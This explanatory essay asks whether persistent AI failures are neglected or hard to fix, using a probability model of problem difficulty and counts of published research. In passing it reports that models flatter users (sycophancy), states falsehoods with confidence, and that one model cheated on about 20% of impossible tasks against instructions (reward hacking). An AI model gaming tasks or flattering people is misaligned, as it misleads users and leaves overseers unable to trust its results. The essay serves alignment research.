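# Measuring the effort spent on fixing an AI failure, to tell neglect from intractability

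## What would it mean for an AI failure to be neglected rather than hard to fix?

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Their developers release new generations every few months. Some faults disappear from one generation to the next, but others keep coming back, such as flattering users, stating falsehoods with confidence, and passing tests without doing the intended task.

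A fault's persistence suggests that it is hard to remove only if people have put a lot of work into removing it, though researchers often take persistence itself as a sign of difficulty. A disease that has no cure after fifty years of well-funded research is probably hard to cure, but one that has no cure after two small grants could be easy or hard. Developers rarely publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to a particular AI fault, so outsiders have to estimate the work from indirect signs such as papers, staff, budgets, and what companies disclose about their training methods.

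### One failure over several generations

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, is a convenient first case because researchers have compared many models on it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 language models from eight companies. Each message described a decision, such as how many paid counting jobs to take on, and stated which way the user was leaning. Another model then counted the considerations in each reply that supported the leaning and those that opposed it. All 54 models gave more support than opposition. The average imbalance has grown slightly since 2024, but not by enough to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). The researchers asked each model to have a friendly conversation in replies of about two sentences, which may itself encourage agreement,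 so the flat trend is more informative than the size of the imbalance.

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested three generations of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts that invite flattery or false agreement. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic), Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. The 2.5 generation was markedly worse, and the best of the 3.0 models scored 1.42, almost the same as 2.0 Flash. These scores need some caution because a Gemini model assigned them, and the five people who checked a sample were Keough himself and members of his immediate circle. *FIGS* (2026) similarly found that eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt.

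Sycophancy may have persisted because capable people with large budgets tried seriously to train it out and could not, or because nobody prioritised it and those people were busy making the models better at programming.

If developers tried hard and failed, the record is evidence that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is hard, and we should expect trouble with failures that matter more than flattery. If they hardly tried, the record is mainly evidence about their priorities, including what they leave undone when nobody forces them to act, and we can learn little from it about what the available techniques can do. A failure that persists despite serious work calls for new ideas, or for caution about deploying the systems at all, whereas one that nobody worked on may only need staff.

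Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 participants. Talking to an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted the reverse. A company that saw similar results internally could reasonably have given sycophancy low priority.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats present failures as some evidence about how alignment will go later, and also as evidence about how companies operate when they are in a rush. In one of its examples, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of a set of impossible tasks even under clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. The post calls this "somewhat alarming" because Anthropic was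 probably trying to bring the rate down. The post makes clear that this is a guess, and without it the 20% rate would be much weaker evidence that the problem is hard to fix.

### Terms

A *failure class* is a kind of unwanted AI behaviour that recurs across prompts, products and models. Sycophancy is one, and so is *hallucination*, which is a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. *Reward hacking*, the cheating in the Mythos example, means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the designers intended.

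Whether a class of failure has persisted can depend on how broadly the class is defined. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) applied an older sycophancy test, with probes such as false premises and pushback against a correct answer, to recent models and found rates at or near zero. On a newer test of social sycophancy, a model accepted the user's framing in half of the cases where the user was in the wrong, but that sample had only ten prompts, so the 50% figure is very imprecise. Still, it is quite possible that developers have fixed sycophancy about facts and left sycophancy about people's conduct largely alone. If so, sycophancy as a broad class has persisted even though sycophancy about facts has not.

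*Effort* is the skilled work, money and computing power spent on reducing a failure class. The common unit is the *researcher-year*, one person working full time for one year. The *difficulty threshold* of a failure class is the total effort needed to solve it, which nobody knows until someone solves it. *Neglect* means that the effort so far is small compared with what similar problems usually take. *Intractability* means that the failure would persist even if people put as much effort into it as they realistically could.

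A developer would normally act against sycophancy in *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text in pretraining into an assistant. Post-training methods include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. Post-training is also a plausible source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, a part of post-training, amplified sycophancy, and a formal argument that optimising against a learned reward can magnify biases in the human preferences it was learned from. A developer who takes a failure seriously may give it a *dedicated training objective*, which is a reward, dataset or training environment built to reduce that one failure.

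Developers also test models before releasing them, but many of these tests are only for information. A *release evaluation* is a test whose result can delay or block the release, which gives the company more reason to attend to the class of failures it covers. At release, the developer usually publishes a *system card*, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A *disclosed mitigation* is any countermeasure the developer describes publicly, there or elsewhere. System cards are the developer's own account, and according to Redwood Research's post, its author and others found Anthropic's models substantially more misaligned in use than a plain reading of the cards would suggest.

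Effort here excludes work that only describes or measures a failure. This distinction matters a lot for sycophancy because, as Conlon and Schwardmann observe, the literature has so far focused on identifying and measuring it. Their own survey of 54 models measured sycophancy well but did not reduce it in any of them. Measurement does help, since developers can hardly train against a behaviour they can't detect. But a field can publish many tests of a failure and very few attempts to fix it, and counting both as effort would then make the failure look much less neglected than it is.

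### Both can be true

An AI failure is neglected if people have done little work on it so far, and intractable if it would persist even if they did as much as they could. A failure can be both, and it helps to compare the effort spent on it with how hard it is to fix.

| | Low difficulty | High difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | Neglected only. The failure persists because few people have worked on it, and a modest programme would remove it. | Neglected and hard. The failure persists for want of work, and it would outlast a modest programme too. |
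| **High effort** | Normally solved. If the failure persists anyway, the work missed the cause, or the developer declined the fix. | Hard only. Serious attempts have failed, and the failure's persistence is evidence of its difficulty. |

When little effort has gone into fixing an AI failure, it persists whether it is easy or hard to fix, so an observer can learn almost nothing about its difficulty from its persistence. An easy failure should usually be gone after a lot of effort, so one that remains is more likely to be hard. Sycophancy could be both neglected and intractable, so it is more useful to ask how much evidence its persistence provides about its difficulty than to ask which of the two it is. That depends on how much effort has gone into fixing it, and a simple probability model can quantify it.

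A failure that is easy to fix can persist even after a lot of work, for at least two reasons. People may have aimed the work at something other than the cause, which is *misdirected effort*. Or they may have found a fix but left it unused because it would mean giving up something the developer values.

Hallucination is the clearest candidate for misdirected effort. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that it persists despite extensive work because of how the field grades models. Most of the main benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance. Training for benchmark scores thus trains models to guess, and further hallucination tests will not change much while the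 dominant benchmarks penalise uncertainty. The argument assumes that developers optimise for those benchmarks, which a company could decide to stop doing on its own.

The same paper also identifies a real difficulty in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has just finished pretraining to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if the text contains no errors. So one type of failure can have a part that is hard to fix at one stage of training and another part that people have been trying to fix in the wrong way.

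Sycophancy looks more like a failure that can be fixed, but with a side effect. Keough added a short instruction that told the models to put truth above agreement, and the average score fell from 2.21 to 1.16. On prompts that demand praise for the user's intellect or abilities, it fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Since a short instruction can do that, sycophancy of the kind these prompts elicit is not intractable. *FIGS* suggests a reason why developers have not built the same effect into their products. An instruction to prioritise accuracy lowered sycophancy in all eight of its models, but seven of them also had significantly more failures of coldness towards the user, a problem the paper calls a "paternalism trap". Reducing sycophancy without losing warmth is a different problem from reducing sycophancy alone, and its difficulty threshold may be much higher.

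It is less clear that users would object to a fix. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable. That counts against the theory that people want ever more flattery. But the experiment only increased sycophancy, so it doesn't show what a developer would lose by reducing it. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. If they are right, users would like a much less sycophantic chatbot less, and sycophancy would persist more because of a commercial choice than a technical limit.

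### Neglectedness as a reason to act

The word "neglected" already has an established use in the literature on choosing causes, where it does a different job. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy states its preference simply: other things equal, it favours causes that get less attention from others. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it. It splits the value of one more worker into three factors:

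good done per extra person = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra person)

The three factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness depends only on how many researchers a problem already has, whatever the problem is. One more researcher is a 10% increase if there are ten and a 0.1% increase if there are a thousand. How much progress a 10% increase would bring depends on solvability, which one has to estimate separately.

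Neglected problems are attractive in this framework because of diminishing returns, since the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that an extra worker makes roughly a tenth as much progress on a problem that already receives ten times the resources. This rule estimates the value of the next researcher-year, which gives a donor or a job-seeker a reason to act, but it doesn't estimate how many researcher-years the whole problem needs. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that, even as a guide to action, the heuristic is much weaker evidence than even a shallow look at the problem itself.

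80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats neglectedness as a good sign only where others have passed over the problem for bad reasons. Its example is research on the causes of ageing, which has very few dedicated institutes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Engineers at an AI company may likewise leave a class of failures alone because they expect the work to fail. Low effort is then a weak sign of difficulty, but an outsider who sees only the low effort cannot tell this case from one in which nobody thought about the failure.

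## How much does failed effort say about difficulty?

In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), Falk, Lipson and Konold consider someone searching for a letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. After one empty drawer, the chance that it is somewhere else rises only to 22%. After four it is 33%, and after seven it is 67%. A fruitless search is weak evidence that the letter is not in the desk until the searcher has opened most of the drawers.

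The same reasoning applies to an AI failure that people have tried and failed to fix. Putting in more effort is like opening more drawers, except that the searcher can count the drawers, and nobody knows in advance how much effort a fix might plausibly need.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a way to handle this in 2014, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, every problem has a threshold D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. The model is meant for one-off problems, such as proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the resources needed even to within a factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also a large task, but people could estimate its cost fairly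 well.

Cotton-Barratt suggests testing for this kind of ignorance by checking that we would put no more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X, whatever the amount X. If we draw such a belief on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the curve should be smooth and broad, probably with one peak. He approximates it with a flat curve between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. This is a *log-uniform* distribution, in which D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000.

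He chose the box mainly because it is easy to work with, and he doesn't claim anyone's beliefs have exactly this shape. In his example, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It is also convenient because every doubling of total effort within the box has the same chance of solving the problem, as judged before the work starts.

Complete ignorance about scale would give a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail towards very large D. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to name a plausible upper limit than to say how thick that tail should be. The choice makes little difference to deciding where to work, because under both distributions the chance that one more unit of effort succeeds is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent. It matters more for judging difficulty. If a problem is still unsolved at b, its difficulty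 must lie outside the box, whereas under a Pareto distribution no amount of failed effort is conclusive.

The approximation breaks down when people know something about how much work a task requires. If part of the task is routine and takes 1,000 units of work, D cannot be below 1,000 and may well be just above it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, D cannot be above 100,000, and much of the probability is concentrated at that value. Fixing an AI failure may well require a minimum amount of work. For example, if researchers can only test a fix for sycophancy by repeating a large part of post-training, small projects without that computing power could not have succeeded, and their failure is no evidence of difficulty.

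One reader of the post asked how long to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model assumes the problem is solvable, and suggested estimating the probability of that separately. Another reader doubted that problem difficulties follow a Pareto distribution and asked whether any set of solved problems had fit one. The second reader also questioned whether technical progress is all-or-nothing, and Cotton-Barratt accepted that it often isn't.

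finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, uses the same model to warn against treating difficulty as a single number. Someone who is sure that a fix needs 1,000 researcher-years would learn nothing from 900 failed ones, and would have to abandon the estimate entirely after 1,100. With D spread over a wide range, the evidence builds up gradually.

### From persistence to a probability

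We can now calculate the probability that a failure is intractable, given that it has persisted through a known amount of effort E. Let b be the most effort people could realistically spend. A failure is intractable if its threshold is above b and tractable if it is below.

Suppose first that the failure is tractable. The chance that D lies between any two amounts x and y inside the box is the width of that interval divided by the width of the whole box, both on the logarithmic scale. The failure is still there after effort E only if D is greater than E, so the chance of that is

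S(E) = ln(b/E) / ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Cotton-Barratt's own formula gives the chance of success by E, which is one minus this.

Now let p be the prior probability that the failure is intractable. An intractable failure is certain to persist, and a tractable one persists with probability S(E). The total chance of persistence is therefore p + (1 − p)S(E). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a failure which has persisted is intractable is the intractable part of that total:

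p / (p + (1 − p)S(E))

As an illustration, let a be 1 researcher-year, b be 100,000 and p be 20%. Nobody has measured these values for any AI failure. Out of 100 failures, 20 would be intractable, and the other 80 would be spread evenly over five tenfold ranges of difficulty, 16 in each. After 100 researcher-years on every failure, people would have solved the 32 in the two easiest ranges. Of the 68 that remain, 20 (29%) would be intractable.

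| Effort without success (researcher-years) | Chance that a tractable failure would still persist, S(E) | Chance that the failure is intractable | Chance that doubling the effort would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 24% | 6% |
| 100 | 60% | 29% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 38% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 56% | 13% |

So in this example, a hundred researcher-years of failed work should barely change anyone's mind, and even after ten thousand, there is still a 44% chance that the failure is tractable.

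These percentages depend heavily on p. After 10,000 researcher-years, a prior of 5% becomes 21% and a prior of 50% becomes 83%. Whatever p is, persistence multiplies the odds of intractability by 1/S(E), which is 1.25 after 10 researcher-years and 5 after 10,000. People who disagree about how hard AI failures usually are can still agree on this factor, provided they agree on the box. The percentages also depend on the upper limit, b. If b were a million and p stayed at 20%, the result after 10,000 researcher-years would be 43% instead of 56%.

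### The next attempt

In the last column of the table, the chance that doubling the effort would work goes up as the failure looks more intractable. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in their problem of searching a desk for a letter. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% after seven empty ones, even though the chance that it is in the desk falls from 80% to 33%. Having fewer places left to look more than makes up for the growing doubt that the letter is there.

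Each doubling of effort on an AI failure takes more work than the last. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds ten researcher-years of work for a 6% chance of success, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 adds ten thousand for a 13% chance. A failure that remains unfixed after a lot of work can therefore be a worse use of one more researcher's time and still have a better chance of being fixed by a very large programme.

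Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that the chance of success per doubling of resources does not vary very much between problems. He takes 10% as his baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would have only a 10% chance of being solved after ten more doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved in theory have better odds than that. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling, as all the figures in the table do.

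Problems can still differ greatly in difficulty. Kwa's tractability is an expectation held by people who don't know D, and in the example the true thresholds of tractable failures differ by a factor of up to 100,000. He also makes exceptions for problems that may be unsolvable in theory, problems that nobody has a plan for solving, and problems where returns are far from logarithmic. Some AI failures could be among these, and Kwa's argument includes no estimate of how many.

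A reader asked Kwa whether he was assuming his conclusion. Kwa replied that he was assuming something that implies it, namely that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness. There is a little evidence for this from mathematics. Kwa notes that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. This suggests that each doubling of effort has about the same chance of success.

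Failed work can also reveal more than the fact that D is greater than E. Kwa imagines a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty, and puts the chance of solving it in the next 100 at probably more than 1%. A reader answered that a student who can't get hints or learn new material may already have tried everything he knows, so less than 1% would be reasonable. The formula treats researchers who have run out of ideas for fixing a failure the same as others who have spent the same effort but still have promising methods to try, even though the first group is in a worse position.

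### When nobody knows the effort

So far we have treated E as known, but for most AI failures it isn't. Suppose a developer has spent either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years on a failure, and outsiders consider the two equally likely. With the same values as before, the failure had a 68% chance of persisting through 100 researcher-years of effort and a 36% chance of persisting through 10,000. Given that it has persisted, the probability that the developer spent only 100 is 68/(68 + 36), or about 65%.

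So the failure's persistence is evidence of both low effort and high difficulty. This example has four possible combinations of effort and difficulty, and persistence changes their probabilities as follows.

| | Before seeing whether the failure persists | After seeing that it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Small effort, tractable | 40% | 46% |
| Small effort, intractable | 10% | 19% |
| Large effort, tractable | 40% | 15% |
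| Large effort, intractable | 10% | 19% |

The most likely explanation is that the failure is tractable and few people have worked on it. The probability that it is intractable has also risen, from 20% to 38%. A known effort of 1,000 researcher-years, the midpoint between 100 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, would give the same result. Learning the true effort would change the probability to 29% if it was 100 researcher-years, or to 56% if it was 10,000, so even an estimate that only distinguishes hundreds of researcher-years from tens of thousands is useful.

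A problem can stay unsolved for decades because nobody has seriously tried to solve it, and this may be true of some of the many hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects these questions on a website. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. When an AI model solved one of the problems, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against treating its age as a sign of difficulty. He thought it more likely that nobody had ever really tried it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

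Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, mostly agree. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and the solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. But three of the solved problems, including the unit distance conjecture, were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers. These had stayed open despite a lot of failed work, and new tools still solved them. D, the effort needed with the methods people have, can drop when the methods improve. Failed attempts from several years ago are therefore weaker evidence that an AI failure is hard to fix today than the same number of recent ones.

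### Effort that follows difficulty

The calculation assumes that effort is unrelated to difficulty, except that people stop when they succeed. It therefore needs no correction if people keep going only because they haven't solved the problem yet. The assumption fails when people have some idea of how hard a problem is and choose their effort accordingly.

The expected difficulty of fixing a failure might raise or lower the effort spent on it. A company may assign a large team to a failure because its engineers already know it is hard to fix, or it may leave the failure alone because they think the work would be hopeless. A reader of Kwa's post argued that severe neglect is often a sign of unusually low tractability. One of the reader's examples was air pollution in China, where rules on foreign funding might stop a donor with a brilliant plan from spending the money.

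To see how much this matters, suppose again that the effort is either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years, and that tractable failures get the large programme half the time. The table shows the chance that a persistent failure is intractable if intractable failures get the large programme 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

| Intractable failures get the large programme | Chance of intractability if the effort was 100 | Chance of intractability if the effort was 10,000 |
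|---|---|---|
| Equally often (50%) | 29% | 56% |
| More often (75%) | 17% | 65% |
| Less often (25%) | 38% | 38% |

If people put more effort into hard failures, the amount of effort is more informative than the basic formula implies. If they avoid hard failures as much as the last row assumes, the amount of effort is uninformative, because the failures that got little work include many that people avoided for good reason. With stronger avoidance, a neglected failure would be more likely to be intractable than a heavily studied one.

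The row that best fits AI companies probably depends on how they set priorities. If they mostly respond to complaints, bad publicity and lost customers, effort may have little to do with difficulty, and the basic formula is a reasonable start. If they let their engineers choose what looks promising, the last row is more realistic. So the reasons people give for starting or declining work on a failure are useful evidence, in addition to the amount of work done.

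### Failures that drop off the list

People who write about persistent AI failures choose from those that developers haven't solved, which are harder on average than the solved ones. Bloom hoped for a similar effect on his list of Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine reports that he wanted modern methods to clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". From January 2024 through August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

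The formula accounts for a failure's survival, so this kind of selection causes no error as long as p is estimated from all failures, not just the survivors. For example, if there are 1,000 failure classes, 200 of them intractable, and each receives 1,000 researcher-years, developers might solve 480. Of the 520 that remain, 38% are intractable. Someone who takes 38% as the prior, because it is the share among well-known failures, and then applies the formula for 1,000 researcher-years will get 61%, having counted the failures' survival twice.

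The opposite mistake is also possible. If developers have fixed sycophancy about facts but not sycophancy about people's conduct, the total for "sycophancy" still includes the work on facts, even though little of that work may have been aimed at conduct. If the total is 1,000 researcher-years and only 100 addressed conduct, the right figure is 29%, not 38%.

### Failures that shrink by degrees

AI failures are usually a matter of degree. A model may hallucinate in 20% of its answers to a set of questions, and its successor in 10%. Under the all-or-nothing model, the failure counts as unsolved in both cases, which leaves out the improvement.

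It may be more realistic to treat a failure class as a collection of smaller problems, each with its own threshold. In a companion piece on research fields, Cotton-Barratt modelled an area with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, where people work on all of them in parallel. They have solved 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000, and 81 after 2,000. If these problems were the parts of one AI failure, the failure would still count as persistent after 2,000 units, even though about four-fifths of them had been solved.

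This kind of model leads to roughly logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt finds some support for this in data from other fields. The total number of drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly over time while spending has grown exponentially, though he notes that running out of easy opportunities may not fully explain this. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to lower costs by a fixed percentage.

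If AI failures behave like manufacturing costs, the evidence of a failure's difficulty is how much its rate drops with each doubling of effort. Take a failure that occurs in 20% of tests after 100 researcher-years of work. If each doubling lowers the rate by a fifth, it will be about 4.5% after 10,000 researcher-years. If each doubling lowers it by a fiftieth, it will still be about 17.5%. The all-or-nothing formula would give 56% in both cases, even though the second failure is much harder to fix.

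Failure rates measured over time are much more informative about difficulty than the fact that a failure persists, but only when combined with an estimate of effort. The flat trend in sycophancy since 2024 could mean either that developers doubled their effort several times with almost no improvement, or that they put in almost no additional work.

### Duplicated and unreported effort

The formula treats E as a single total, as if every researcher-year built on all the previous ones. Suppose ten companies have each spent 100 researcher-years on a failure. If they tried different methods and shared their results, E is close to 1,000 and the chance of intractability is 38%. If they all tried the same few methods in secret, E is closer to 100 and the chance is 29%. The repeated work has some value, since one team may succeed with a method that another applied badly, but the teams explore much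 less than they would by trying different methods and sharing their results.

Duplication happens even where results are public. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI system and then human experts examined 700 Erdős problems listed as open. They classed 13 as addressed, five by solutions that seemed to be new and eight by solutions already in the literature. AI companies publish far less about their training than mathematicians do about their proofs, so they probably repeat each other's failed attempts more often.

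Secrecy also hides some effort entirely. Tao has complained that people announce the successes of AI systems in mathematics but rarely the failures, and the same is probably true of attempts to fix AI systems. An outsider who counts published work will miss attempts that went nowhere, which are the ones that bear on difficulty. Duplication makes a count of effort too high and unreported failures make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A tenfold error matters most for heavily studied failures. Mistaking 10 researcher-years for 100 changes the estimated chance of intractability from 24% to 29%, while mistaking 1,000 for 10,000 changes it from 38% to 56%.

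## What do publication counts show?

Papers are the most visible product of research, so counting them is the easiest way to estimate how much work has gone into a problem. Economists have counted papers on diseases to find out how much progress each unit of research produced.

### Papers per disease

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the output of research in a field divided by the amount of research. For crops, they estimated the amount of research from spending. Medical research spending is hard to split up by disease, so for medicine they counted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature whose indexers label each paper by subject. They also separately counted only the papers labelled as clinical trials.

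Other studies treat papers as the output of research, but here they are the input. The output is the years of life that people gain when fewer of them die from the disease:

years of life saved = (share of deaths caused by the disease) × (average years of life lost by someone who dies of it) × (percentage fall in its death rate)

Research productivity is this figure divided by the number of papers or trials.

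| Disease and period | Papers grew by a factor of | Productivity per paper fell by a factor of | Trials grew by a factor of | Productivity per trial fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 22.6 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 24.2 | 25.3 |

Progress against these diseases continued, but there was less of it per paper or trial. For both cancer measures, productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder to find. If research on AI failures follows this pattern, slow progress in the first few years of work on a failure would be weak evidence that it is hard to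 fix.

For all cancers, productivity hardly changed if effort is measured by counting every paper, but fell almost fivefold if only trials are counted. Counting trials is the better model for measuring effort on an AI failure, because a trial tests a treatment, while many other papers only describe the disease. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be a count of papers that test a remedy.

The main criticism of Bloom and colleagues' count of trials is that it includes many papers that are not trials. In *Counting Clinical Trials*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) found that PubMed's label is also applied to papers that only discuss trials, such as literature reviews, and is missing from some real trials. Counts based on the label also depend on how indexers use it. They gave the label "Clinical Trial" to 19,937 papers in 2005 and to only 7,518 in 2006, apparently because they had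 started to use more specific labels.

To get a more accurate count, Durvasula and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 64,000 abstracts, trained smaller language models on its answers, and tested them against abstracts the researchers had labelled by hand. About 18 of every 100 papers selected were still mistakes, far fewer than with the standard methods. By this count, the number of published drug trials stayed flat from 2010, while the number of papers citing trials nearly doubled. The researchers read 200 of the citing papers and found that one was itself a trial and 37%, the largest group, were reviews of existing work.

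This criticism shows that the literature on a problem can grow quickly while the number of attempts to solve it stays the same. It doesn't invalidate the table above, because the new count starts in 2010 and the cancer figures end in 2006.

### Counting papers on AI failures

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a similar count for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from the websites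 of Anthropic and OpenAI.

They then searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to safety and reliability, which cut the collection by about half. An OpenAI language model screened the remaining papers for relevance, which left 1,178. The model also sorted these into eight categories, such as "alignment" and "testing and evaluation". No category corresponds to a single failure class, and papers on sycophancy ended up in several.

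For that reason, Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words related to particular risks. Their "behavioral" group combines sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking. Their "accuracy" group covers hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors.

The counts use *fractional authorship*, which divides each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors are at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. After this adjustment, the collection contains 1,527 corporate and 3,578 academic papers. The counts for the two groups of interest are as follows.

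| Group | Corporate papers | Share of all corporate papers | Academic papers | Share of all academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

The companies published only about one paper a year on the four behavioral topics combined. They published four times as many on accuracy, which made up about twice as large a share of their output as it did of the universities' output. This fits with hallucination being a widely studied failure.

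Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" behavioral and business risks in deployed systems. The counts support this for published research, but the corporate average hides large differences between companies. Google DeepMind (which here includes the rest of Google) accounts for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, while Anthropic has 62 and OpenAI 64, so the average mostly reflects Google's research. The three sycophancy papers that Strauss and colleagues single out all came from Anthropic. If almost all of those papers' authors worked there, the three would be about 5% of Anthropic's papers, more than ten times the corporate average.

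### Work that companies don't publish

Publication counts underestimate effort, probably by a lot, because they miss unpublished work. For example, an engineer who changes a reward to make a chatbot less flattering may never write a paper about it. Strauss and colleagues describe content moderation as a widely deployed safeguard, yet they found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. Companies must have built most moderation systems without publishing the work.

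*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why companies might not publish their safety research. The research may also make models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. It may have national security implications, or staff may not want to spend time writing a paper. These reasons don't apply equally to every failure. Research on resisting attacks is especially likely to stay secret because it could help attackers, and Delaney and colleagues think this area is less neglected than its paper count suggests. Publishing work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, carries less risk. Ranking failures by number of papers can therefore give the wrong order, even if companies do as much unpublished work as published work overall.

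Unpublished work could considerably change a judgement of difficulty. Suppose that all 22 behavioral papers were attempts to fix the same failure, and that each took two researcher-years (a guess), for a total of 44. With the earlier illustrative values, including thresholds between 1 and 100,000 researcher-years, the failure's persistence would raise the probability that it is intractable from 20% to 27%. If the true effort, including unpublished work, was ten times larger, the probability would be 35%, and if it was a hundred times larger, 48%. We can't tell from the publication record which of these is closest.

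Companies also seem to be publishing less. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind had slowed its releases of research to keep a competitive edge. This makes counts for recent years too low, and could make a company appear to be losing interest in a failure when it has only stopped writing about it. But the number of papers also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have much less reason for secrecy. Academics there probably weren't doing less work on generative AI in 2024, so some of the fall may come from gaps in the database.

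The count is also too low because Strauss and colleagues included research posts from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites but left out system cards, which disclose many mitigations. It is hard to say how much effort this omits, because system cards also contain a lot of testing, which isn't effort to fix a failure. Adding them would probably improve the count most for misuse safeguards and for failures that developers test for at every release.

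### Papers that a search misses

A keyword search finds only papers that use the expected words, which again makes the count too low. The published list for the accuracy group includes "hallucinations" and "factual error" but not "truthfulness" or "factuality", which many researchers use for the same problem. The behavioral list includes "reward-hacking" but not "specification gaming", another name for much the same thing. The main database search also required every paper to mention language models or something similar, so it would miss most earlier research on reward hacking in game-playing systems.

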